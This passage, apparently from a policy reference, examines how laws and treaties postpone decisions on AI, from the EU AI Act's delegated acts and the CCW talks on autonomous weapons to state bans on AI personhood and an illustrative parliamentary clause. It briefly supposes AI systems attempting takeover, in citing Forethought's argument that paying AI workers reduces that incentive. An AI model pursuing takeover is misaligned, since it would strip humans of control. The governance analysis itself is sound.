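Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states. It then notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object and can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 out of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

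These thresholds can decide the outcome. In 2022 the Commission used a delegated act under a different law to classify some gas and nuclear power projects as sustainable investments. In Parliament, 278 members voted to object and 328 voted against. The objection needed 353 votes, so it would have failed even if no one had voted against it.

The AI Act gives the Commission these powers for five years from 1 August 2024. At least nine months before the period ends, the Commission must report on how it has used them. The powers then renew automatically for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end of each period. Either can also revoke the powers at any time.

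The five-year limit therefore works more like a review clause than a sunset clause. If nobody opposes an extension by about the beginning of May 2029, the Commission keeps its powers until 2034. The deadline is also badly timed for Parliament, since European elections are due around June 2029. Members who want to oppose an extension will have to do so by the last weeks before the campaign. Because elections also come every five years, later deadlines will fall at the same point in the cycle. A four-year limit would have avoided this.

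Automatic extension is still a reasonable choice for the AI Act. If the powers lapsed by accident, the high-risk list and the computation threshold would stay as they were until legislators passed a new law, and could quickly become outdated. But the Commission can also use these powers to weaken the rules, and those changes would also take effect if Parliament and the Council did nothing. Legislators could have required a positive vote to remove a use from the list and kept the present procedure for adding one.

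Ordinary legislation can sometimes be quick. The EU took more than three years to pass the original AI Act, but only about eight months to pass the July 2026 amendment that delayed the high-risk rules. Some changes need a new law. The Commission cannot use a delegated act to add a ninth area to the high-risk list or ban another AI practice, and the EU's treaties reserve the essential elements of any subject for legislators. Whether AI systems can have rights would surely be an essential element. In its yearly assessments under Article 112, the Commission can recommend changes that it has no power to make itself.

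### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

A treaty is usually harder to update than an EU law, because each country has to ratify the changes. But the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members adjust, without ratification, the limits on chemicals it already covers.

Governments try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, they can adopt it with two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it. Under the whaling treaty, by contrast, a member can exempt itself by objecting. In practice, governments have agreed on adjustments by consensus, perhaps partly because a country that refuses to compromise knows the others could outvote it.

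| Procedure | What it can change | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | High-risk uses within eight areas, and the computation threshold | If neither Parliament nor the Council objects in time |
| Montreal adjustment | Limits on chemicals already covered | Six months after formal notice, for all members |
| Montreal amendment | Other terms, including which chemicals are covered | After enough countries ratify it, and only for those that do |

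The faster procedure helped the treaty keep up with the science. In 1987 the developed countries agreed only to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

At the 1990 meeting, the parties agreed on both an adjustment and an amendment in the same week. The adjustment took effect in March 1991. The amendment, which added new chemicals, did not take effect until August 1992, and then only for countries that had ratified it. Ratification can take much longer. The parties agreed in 2016 to add a group of powerful greenhouse gases called HFCs, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

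The adjustment procedure depends on an earlier agreement about what to control. In 1987 governments accepted that CFCs were a problem and disagreed mainly about how much to cut and how quickly, so they could leave those numbers open, with scientific panels reporting at least every four years. Producers were also developing substitutes, which made each new deadline easier to accept.

An AI treaty could use adjustments in the same way to change limits on training computation or the size at which owners must register chip clusters. It could also require a majority in each of two groups, countries with frontier AI companies and all other countries, so that neither group could change the limits alone and no single country would have a veto. But a country that expected to lose such a vote might refuse to join, and the US and China would probably both demand a veto at first.

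Questions such as AI ownership or voting rights have no number to adjust. Governments could agree on a procedure for changing an AI system's maximum daily working hours, for example, but only after deciding that AI systems should have labour protections.

### Who benefits from easy amendment

*Constitutions Unentrenched* (Versteeg and Zackin, 2016) shows that people revise most democratic constitutions often, so these constitutions do a poor job of protecting broad principles from later majorities. Many constitutional theorists assume that a constitution should provide this protection. The paper uses data on national and US state constitutions, and examines the periods when different regions moved away from texts that were hard to change.

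One study found that the drafters of constitutions were trying to control the people who interpret and carry them out. Drafters who distrust judges or officials can write very specific rules, which leave less room for interpretation. But specific rules become outdated, so people have to keep amending them. A constitution that is easy to change can therefore still constrain a government, as long as the government cannot change it alone.

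One good reason to make AI rules easy to amend is that legislators can then write detailed rules instead of vague principles. A principle that AI systems deserve "appropriate consideration" would leave the decision to whoever applied it, perhaps a court or an AI company. The problem would be worse if a government trained an AI system to enforce its constitution, because the system's reading of a vague clause could last for a very long time. Legislators who wrote detailed rules and updated them every few years would keep more of the decision for themselves and their successors.

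However, Versteeg and Zackin's findings concern what drafters were trying to achieve. They do not establish that frequent amendment leaves later majorities with more choices, which depends on who can make the amendments. In nearly all US states, voters must approve constitutional amendments, so legislators cannot rewrite the limits on their own power by themselves. Where a legislature can amend the constitution alone, one election may be enough to remove those limits.

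Hungary is the standard warning about supermajority rules that a smaller majority can repeal. In 1995 its parliament required a four-fifths majority to approve the procedure for drafting a new constitution, so that no government could write one alone. But two-thirds of the members could amend the existing constitution, including this requirement. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won about 53% of the party-list vote and 68% of the seats. They repealed the four-fifths rule and passed a new constitution the next year without opposition support. The new constitution required two-thirds majorities to change laws on subjects such as family policy and pensions, which made it harder for a later government with a smaller majority to reverse the Fidesz government's choices.

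Fidesz was able to use easy amendment rules to make later amendment difficult without breaking the law. Drafters can guard against this by making the amendment rule protect itself, so that removing a four-fifths requirement also takes four-fifths of the votes. They can also require any proposal to raise a threshold to pass by the new, higher margin. Neither rule would stop a party that was prepared to break the law.

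Even a fair amendment rule cannot reopen a choice whose effects are irreversible. A simple majority could give AI systems the vote, and a later majority could legally take it away, but by then AI systems might cast most of the votes. A parliament could also repeal a law that allowed mining in space, but companies might already have used up the best sites. It therefore makes sense to let a simple majority make changes that are easy to reverse, such as changes to reporting duties, and to require broader agreement and a second vote for changes that would be hard to undo.

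## Keeping a body able to decide

A review date or an amendment rule is useful only if somebody can act on it. If the date arrives and the responsible body lacks members, money or power, the existing rule continues. The risk is greatest when time is short. MacAskill's proposed AI convention would last a month, and delegates could easily spend that month arguing about who gets a vote.

### What a decision forum needs

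A decision forum needs legal authority, suitable members, a workable voting rule, money, staff, and access to information. Losing any one of these can leave it unable to make a postponed decision.

Legal authority is the power to make decisions that others must follow. A committee without it can only advise, so companies could go on owning their AI systems as before even if the committee wrote an excellent report on AI rights.

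The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which works much like a court, needs three members to hear an appeal, and every government in the organisation has to accept each appointment. The United States thought the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers and began blocking appointments in 2017. By December 2019 only one member was left, and it now has none. Countries still have a right to appeal, and a ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a country that loses a case can stop the ruling indefinitely by appealing.

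A voting rule can also keep a body from deciding, even when every seat is full. Suppose each of 128 countries has a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, and they decide independently. Under a consensus rule, which lets any one country block the proposal, it has about a 28% chance of passing.

A body's money and staff are easy to cut because nobody has to repeal the law that created it. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. It stopped funding the office in 1995, but the law that set it up is still in force. Congress's audit agency did not set up a team to do similar work until 2019.

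A forum also needs to see the evidence. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment, for example, kept evidence from legislators as well as competitors. A regulator with no right to inspect developers' systems would have to rely on the developers' own claims about whether AI had crossed a threshold. Intelsat's interim committee had an advantage because it was already running the satellite system whose future it had to report on.

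Drafters can protect the deciding body fairly easily by letting members stay in office until their successors arrive and by funding the body for a year or two beyond the review date.

### Thirty years without a treaty

The Conference on Disarmament has survived for decades without being able to act. Its 65 member states include every country with nuclear weapons, and they meet in Geneva for 24 weeks a year. They decide everything by consensus, including what to negotiate.

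The conference used to produce treaties under this rule, such as the ban on chemical weapons that it completed in 1992. In 1996 it had almost finished a nuclear test ban when India blocked the text. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, and it passed 158 to 3. The conference has not concluded a treaty since. In 2009 its members agreed to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. Pakistan feared that the ban would make India's larger stockpile a permanent advantage, so it blocked the practical arrangements, and the negotiations never began.

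A deadlocked forum has some value, because it keeps knowledgeable diplomats in contact and could move quickly if the main powers changed their minds. But it also gives countries that don't want a treaty an argument against starting talks anywhere else. Russia used that argument in September 2026, when it said that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

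Autonomous weapons can find and attack targets with little or no human control. Governments have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts landmines, incendiary weapons and several other kinds of arms through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before the parties set up a formal expert group.

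The *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW reproduces the mandate that governments gave this group in 2023. The group had to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. It was to meet for ten days a year, finish its work preferably before the end of 2025, and report to a review conference in November 2026.

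The convention had trouble running its meetings. In September 2025, three regional groups each said they could not find anyone to chair that year's meeting of the parties. Uganda's ambassador eventually agreed to do it, on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and deal only with administration. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Some governments had also not paid their dues.

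The expert group missed its preferred date but adopted a report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on risk and accountability. Austria said a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted to use the text as the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a place for discussion.

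At the review conference in November, a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the proposal to keep both countries on board. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome.

| Time | Proposed task |
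|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

The parties now have until 2028 to finish this instrument and have not decided whether it will be binding. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the US, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. If all 100 belong to the CCW, they make up more than three-quarters of its parties, enough to pass a proposal even under the whaling treaty's voting rule.

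The conference's Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament, since it came after more than ten years of talks in a deeply divided world. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. The new date is better than none, but it has the same weakness as the UN Charter's review clause, because governments can meet the date without making the decision most of them want. Any party can also veto a binding text in 2028.

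The consensus rule is only part of the explanation. Under the same rule, the CCW's parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies depended on them. Autonomous weapons have already appeared in conflicts, and the countries developing them have more to lose from a ban than they did in 2014. Postponing the decision may therefore have made consensus harder to reach.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW, as some observers suggest. Governments that thought its rules on landmines were too weak negotiated a complete ban elsewhere in 1997. Most countries joined, but the US, Russia and China did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard in the same way, though without those three countries it would not cover many of the most capable weapons.

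A less drastic reform would keep consensus for new obligations but let a majority settle procedure. A country may need a veto over its own obligations, but it doesn't need the power to stop other countries from meeting. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November conference, and its procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

### The UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue

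The UN has separate bodies for non-military AI. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025) created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They first met on 3 March 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*) and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

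The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 attendees from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries. The Dialogue's main product was a summary by the two co-chairs.

| Body | What it can study or discuss | What it can decide |
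|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Research on non-military AI | The content of its own reports |
| Global Dialogue | International cooperation on non-military AI | Nothing binding |
| CCW review conference | Autonomous weapons | A new protocol, if no party objects, for countries that choose to join it |

The panel could summarise research on whether AI systems are conscious, but it could not recommend giving them rights. The Dialogue could discuss AI rights as an ethical question, but it lasts at most two days a year and has many other subjects to cover. Neither body could decide who should control an AGI project, and the military side of such a project would be outside their mandates.

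The second Dialogue is due to take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Dialogue's co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will inform a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology.

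Even agreeing on priorities may be difficult. EJIL:Talk! points out that the EU, Australia and Uruguay based their statements at the first Dialogue partly on human rights, while a joint statement by the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. Wider access to AI technology seems a more promising subject for agreement because it came up repeatedly.

The General Assembly "may" decide at the September review whether the two bodies should continue, but its resolution sets no default if the Assembly makes no decision. In that case, the panel could still run out of members when their terms end in about 2029. The panel and the Dialogue also have to rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, so they could gradually stop operating without a vote to close them.

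The AI panel has no assembly of governments, so it can report every year, but governments may find its conclusions easier to ignore. By contrast, governments help choose the questions for the UN's climate panel and approve its summaries line by line, and each cycle takes six or seven years. Four of the AI panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. They know how developers work, but they also have interests to disclose.

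### Building capacity before anyone needs it

*Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a strategy for governments that do not yet know what rules advanced AI needs. Governments should build the ability to regulate now and avoid heavy regulation until it is clearly necessary. The paper is mainly about "transformative" AI, which could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

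They argue from five assumptions. Transformative AI could arrive within about ten years, and its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Nobody knows exactly how it will develop or how best to govern it. It will eventually need some governance, because it has both military and civilian uses. Finally, capable institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may start too late.

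The argument depends heavily on the last assumption, which the pace of AI makes plausible. If a new agency needed two years to hire experts and learn its job, AI time horizons would grow about 48-fold in that time on METR's faster trend.

Most of the proposed measures would give governments better information. Developers would have to report on their most advanced systems, and the law would protect employees who warn officials about serious dangers. Governments would test models before release and share information with close allies. Regulators could update legal definitions faster than legislators can amend a statute. Bullock (2026) also wants to make government hiring easier, and notes that the UK's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

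Winter and Bullock expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but to have almost no effect on innovation. That seems right for whistleblower protection. Mandatory testing before release could be more expensive for developers, especially if a short-staffed agency kept them waiting.

Critics may object that governments will never use this capacity, or will use it badly. Bullock describes a libertarian version of this worry, that a government with the capacity will imagine problems to use it on. A regulator might also be captured, meaning it starts to serve the companies it regulates or the politicians who appoint its leaders. One reader of Bullock's article thought that a US Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, which lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, would make it much harder to build an expert staff there.

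A calculation with invented numbers suggests that abuse of an agency's powers is a more serious worry than its cost. Suppose an agency costs $100 million a year for ten years, and there is a 5% chance that the country will need it. The agency is worth having if it would do more than $20 billion of good when needed, which is less than 0.1% of what the US economy produces in a year. If there is also a 10% chance that officials abuse its powers and do $100 billion of damage, that threshold rises to $220 billion.

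Bullock accepts that he cannot rule out abuse. He replies that if public demand for regulation rose suddenly, officials who did not understand the technology could write much worse rules, so companies might also prefer a competent regulator. This reasonably answers the worry about unused capacity, but it is less convincing about capture, since a captured agency could be highly competent.

Legislators could reduce the danger by letting an agency collect information now while keeping its strongest powers inactive. Those powers might take effect only after a vote or a certified event, and expire after a year unless legislators renewed them. The agency could still misuse reporting duties to harass a company or leak its secrets, but it could not shut the company down.

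Radical optionality also has critics who want more regulation. Bullock acknowledges that people who are confident strict rules would do more good than harm have no reason to wait, though he thinks they should still prefer his approach to the status quo. Companies also keep acting while a government prepares, so choices that would be hard to reverse, such as those about space mining, need interim limits as well as experts.

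### The dispute over blocking state AI laws

Bullock also wants the US to avoid blocking state AI laws too early or too broadly. State legislatures can make decisions about AI, but Congress can take away that authority by passing a federal law that overrides state laws (preemption).

The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would not have replaced state rules with federal ones. Its supporters then tried and failed to add a similar measure to that year's defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, and asked officials to draft a preemption law for Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but lawsuits and lost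 funding can make a state reconsider. The Justice Department had joined xAI's case against Colorado's AI Act by the time the state repealed the law.

Supporters of preemption have a serious case. States considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and a developer that has to follow many different laws may spend heavily on lawyers, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. AI services also cross state borders, so a developer may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere. People in Texas could then live under rules that only Californians had voted for. Supporters add that defence and competition with China are national concerns, which Congress is better placed to weigh than fifty legislatures.

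These are good reasons for a national rule, but a moratorium alone does not create one. A federal safety standard that replaces state laws is a decision that people can judge on its merits. If Congress only blocks state laws, companies can do what they choose, subject to general laws such as those on fraud. Congress could say that it was leaving the question open, but developers would have no special duties for as long as it remained deadlocked.

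A moratorium would probably also make Congress less likely to act. Companies that dislike a patchwork of state laws have a reason to support a federal law. If Congress removed the patchwork first, many of them would be content with no law. Congress would also have less evidence, because California's incident reports could disappear along with the law that requires them.

State laws can cause lock-in too, if companies build their systems around a poor rule in one large state. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1967, when it overrode state emission standards for new cars but let California apply for permission to set stricter ones. Manufacturers faced two sets of rules instead of fifty, and regulators could learn from the comparison. The arrangement lasted for decades, although in 2025 Congress voted to revoke three of California's permissions.

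An AI law could tie preemption to a working federal regulator. The law would override state laws only on subjects where federal rules were already in force, and states would regain their authority if Congress stopped funding the regulator or left it without enough members to make decisions. Companies would get one national rule and have a reason to want the regulator to keep working.

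## A worked example: postponing the legal status of AI systems

William MacAskill's draft treaty for an international AGI project postpones its permanent terms. They are due within five years after AGI is developed or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The draft is an appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he calls work in progress and expects to be wrong in its details. The postponement clause is still worth testing because drafters in a hurry might copy one like it.

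The permanent terms would be due in 2035 if developers built AGI in 2030, and in 2045 if they built it in 2042 or never. A missed or disputed declaration therefore could not postpone the deadline past 2045.

### Gaps in the draft treaty

An expert committee would decide when AI had become AGI, but only "if necessary". The draft does not specify who appoints the committee or who can ask it to rule. The United States would hold 52% of the project's shares, and therefore 52% of the votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, and appointing the committee is not on the list of major decisions that need a larger one. The US could presumably choose the members alone, or appoint none. It might prefer a late declaration, since the interim terms that favour it would then last longer.

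The draft assigns nobody to prepare or convene the talks, whereas Intelsat's interim agreement assigned both tasks. The draft also has no voting rule for the permanent terms. The closest is the rule for amending the treaty, which requires two-thirds of the votes, so the US could block any change.

The US might also be able to make changes alone. The other eight founding members would share 15% of the project, countries in good standing would receive 10%, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Companies get no votes, so if they bought the whole 23%, the US would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. MacAskill's main proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds (six) of the nine founding members, but the draft treaty omits that requirement.

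The biggest gap is that nothing specifies what happens if the talks fail. If the interim treaty continued, the US could stall and keep its majority. If the treaty ended, its members' promise not to train very large models without the project's approval would end too. A country that expected to win the resulting race could threaten to let the treaty expire unless it got better terms.

Five years may be too long, since MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to take months or a few years. His main proposal gives weaker members some protection by placing half of the data centres outside the US and letting the leaders of every founding member shut any of them down. These kill switches would help members keep their bargaining power until the talks, but they are also missing from the draft treaty.

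### State laws with no review date

The draft treaty does not mention rights for AI systems, but several US states have already legislated against AI personhood. A 2022 Idaho law, now in the Idaho Code as *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars every governmental entity, expressly including the courts and the Legislature, from granting or recognising AI personhood. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI from its legal definition of "person", after votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

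*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four states that prohibit AI personhood. North Dakota often appears on lists of such states, but its legislators removed the prohibition from their bill and passed only a general definition of "person" (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026).

More bills may follow. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 to 2 in March 2026. It had apparently not become law by June, when its sponsor said in an interview that he would look for ways to bring back some of his AI proposals (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In Kentucky, a Democratic representative is introducing a similar bill (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

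Supporters have a good practical reason for these laws. If a company's AI system injures someone, the victim needs to be able to sue the company. The Oklahoma sponsor wanted to stop people from using AI to claim legal standing or avoid accountability, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026).

But The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) finds that none of the state laws and bills has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review, and argues that they close the question permanently. That is too strong, since a later legislature can repeal an ordinary law, even one that supposedly binds it. Still, nobody has to consider repeal, and AI systems cannot vote for legislators who would.

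Such laws might also discourage research. In 1996 the US Congress barred the national public health agency from spending money to promote gun control. Funding for research on gun violence fell by 96%, even though Congress had not banned that research.

The Regulatory Review suggests a ten-year expiry date, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. An expiry date would be a fairly mild measure, because the end of a ban would not make any AI system a person and would only let courts and other public bodies consider the question again. Utah's ban also covers rivers, plants and animals, so its expiry would reopen the question for them too, unless legislators first separated AI from the rest.

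### Metzinger's ban until 2050

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would postpone the creation of conscious AI itself. *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that nobody can estimate the risk of suffering in AI without a good theory of consciousness. The number of suffering systems could be enormous, and the harm could be irreversible.

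Metzinger couples the ban with a duty to fund research that might justify ending it early, extending it or narrowing it. To start this research, he proposes four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and be in a state that it wants to end. It must also experience that state as simply real, and so be unable to distance itself from it. If engineers could reliably prevent any one of these conditions, they could build systems that do not suffer. The list gives a later decision-maker something specific to look for, although it may be wrong. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's whole case rests on a category error.

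The plan has a date and a way of producing evidence, but no forum, vote or fallback. Read literally, the ban ends in 2050 if nobody acts. Metzinger also writes that it should last until 2050 "or until we know what we are doing", which could mean much longer. Another weakness is the word "knowingly", because a company could avoid the ban by never investigating whether its systems might be conscious.

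If Metzinger's ban worked, no AI system would suffer while people waited, but people would give up some research and perhaps some useful products. Under the state laws, people give up very little, but the laws do nothing for an AI system that can suffer.

A country could adopt both approaches. Hoel and Aguirre strongly oppose AI personhood, which they think would lead to humans losing power, but they too want developers to build systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. People who disagree about AI rights might therefore agree not to create conscious AI for now.

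### An illustrative clause

The clause below is this reference's own illustration of how a national parliament could postpone the question.

1. An AI system may not own property, vote, hold public office, or run a company without a human who answers for it. Whoever operates an AI system is liable for the harm it causes.
2. No one may deliberately build a conscious AI system or train an AI system to hide signs of suffering. The AI Status Commission may license exceptions for research.
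3. The government, the opposition and the national academy of sciences each choose three members of the Commission, who serve until their successors arrive. The Commission may inspect any AI system. Its funding continues for at least a year after the next date by which Parliament must vote.
4. Any regulator, university or group of ten members of Parliament may ask the Commission whether an AI system meets the indicators of consciousness in most leading theories. The Commission must answer within 60 days. If it answers yes, Parliament must vote within six months.
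5. Parliament must vote by 31 December 2031, even if the Commission has never answered yes.
6. Parliament must choose between keeping these rules, adding protections against suffering, giving some AI systems limited and revocable legal powers, and any other draft that a tenth of its members support. If no option wins a majority, Parliament votes again on the two most popular.
7. Each decision lasts for at most five years, and Parliament must vote again before it ends. A permanent decision needs two-thirds of the votes, twice, with an election in between.
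8. If Parliament misses a deadline, the protections that the Commission recommends apply for two years. The other rules stay in force, and Parliament must vote before the two years end.

### What the choices cost

The provisional rule keeps people in control and gives victims someone to sue. It also prevents companies from settling the question first. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of company run entirely by an AI agent, which would in practice give the agent many of a corporation's rights. A company formed in Delaware can usually do business in other states, so the experiment could spread quickly.

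If some AI systems can suffer, most of the harm from this rule would fall on them, because their owners could keep copying them, putting them to work and deleting them until 2031. People might also miss out on some benefits. Forethought argues that an AI system that owned itself and earned wages would have less reason to attempt a takeover, and that having to pay AI workers would slow the intelligence explosion. The clause gives up these possible benefits because property rights would be hard to take back.

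The event trigger relies on an argument in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). Scientists disagree about what consciousness is, but many of their theories suggest compatible indicators, so there would be fairly wide agreement that a being with most of these indicators was conscious. The Commission should publish its list of theories before examining any system, so that it cannot choose theories to suit the result. All the leading theories could still be wrong, in which case an AI system could suffer for years without triggering a vote.

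A positive answer triggers a parliamentary vote rather than granting rights, because consciousness would not settle whether an AI system should have them. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that even a conscious AI system should not automatically have the rights of an animal, and that people should by default be allowed to switch it off. Hoel and Aguirre add that even if today's AI, which works in large swarms, were conscious, it would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. Since a false alarm would lead only to a vote, the trigger can be fairly sensitive.

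The latest date is much earlier than MacAskill's or Metzinger's. Parliament may have learned little by 2031, but it could then keep the rules for another five years. A date in 2045 would save some parliamentary time but risk leaving a bad rule in place for two decades.

The Commission resembles the British animal sentience committee that The Regulatory Review offers as a model. Ministers must respond to that committee's reports in Parliament within three months, and they can extend the law to more kinds of invertebrates by regulation. The Commission would need stronger inspection powers, which would be expensive and could expose companies' secrets.

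Parliament's option of limited legal powers draws on *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026). Under that proposal, an AI system could run its own affairs through a company, but would lose its autonomy immediately if it broke criminal law. Repeated, substantiated complaints would lead to an investigation. People could therefore reverse the experiment, but losing autonomy could badly harm a system that cared about it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests periodic reviews at which the government should have to justify keeping an AI system suspended. Parliament could add the same duty if it chose to grant limited legal powers.

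The fallback gives companies a reason to want a vote, because delay could bring new protections that they would have to pay for. It does not give AI systems property or political power, so supporters of those rights would gain little by blocking a decision. But the fallback also lets the Commission influence the vote by recommending strict protections. Letting a tenth of members propose a rival draft limits that influence.

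### Putting numbers on three cases

As before, deferral is worthwhile if the chance of a good later decision is greater than (N + c − F) / (L − F). The numbers in the table are hypothetical, and N, the value of deciding now, is 50 in each case.

| Case | Good later decision (L) | Fallback (F) | Cost of waiting (c) | Chance needed | Chance assumed | Value of deferral | First part to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
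| Slow progress | 70 | 45 | 2 | 28% | 60% | 58 | Event trigger |
| Very fast progress | 100 | −20 | 10 | 67% | 30% | 6 | Six-month limit for the vote |
| Captured forum | 100 | 20 | 5 | 44% | 10% | 23 | Commission |

Each value combines the interests of people and AI systems, so it depends on whose interests count and how much. Someone who agrees with Hoel and Aguirre might value permanently banning AI personhood today at 90 and the provisional rule at 85, because the two are similar. If L were 100 and c were 5, that person would want at least a 67% chance of a good later decision before agreeing to wait.

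#### Slow progress

Suppose AI improves slowly and no system meets the indicators by 2031. The trigger would be the first mechanism to fail, because it would never bring the question back. This could easily happen. In a survey of 582 AI researchers, cited by The Regulatory Review, the median respondent gave a 25–30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade.

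The latest date forces Parliament to vote even if the trigger has not fired. Without that date, the chance of a good later decision might drop from 60% to 20%, and deferral would be worth 48, slightly less than deciding now. L is only 70 because Parliament may not know much more when it votes than it does today. The fallback is fairly tolerable in this case because there would be fewer capable AI systems for the provisional rule to harm.

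#### Very fast progress

Suppose an intelligence explosion begins in 2028, and the number of AI systems doubles every month. A university asks the Commission about a new model. The Commission takes its full 60 days to answer yes, and Parliament then takes its full six months to vote. By then, there are 256 times as many AI systems as when the university asked. If they can suffer, the harm is far greater. The economy may also depend on them so heavily that legislators no longer feel free to change the rules.

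The six-month limit fails first. A positive answer could instead trigger an immediate ban on new copies of the model and give Parliament only 30 days. If this raised the value of the fallback to 20 and the chance of a good decision to 60%, deferral would be worth 53, even with the loss from waiting rising to 15. This change would burden people heavily, since hospitals and businesses could not expand their use of the model, and some companies might move abroad. The number of systems would still quadruple before the Commission answered.

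#### A forum controlled by those who gain from delay

AI companies would gain from delay if they expected any change to reduce their control over their systems. They already try to influence the rules. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, writes that the group deliberately removed artificial suffering from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought discussing long-term risks would hurt their marketing.

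If companies win over most of the Commission's members, the Commission can reject every request and recommend no protections. The latest date still requires a vote, but if Parliament misses that date, the fallback adds no protections. Splitting the appointments three ways makes capture harder, though a rich industry could fund both main parties and many of the scientists.

Parliament could write some minimum protections into the clause itself, such as letting AI systems end abusive conversations, so that the fallback would not depend on the Commission. If that raised F to 40, deferral would be worth 41, still less than deciding now. Deferral would be better only if the chance of a good later decision also rose from 10% to more than 25%. An independent panel that heard appeals against the Commission's answers might help, if companies did not control the panel too.

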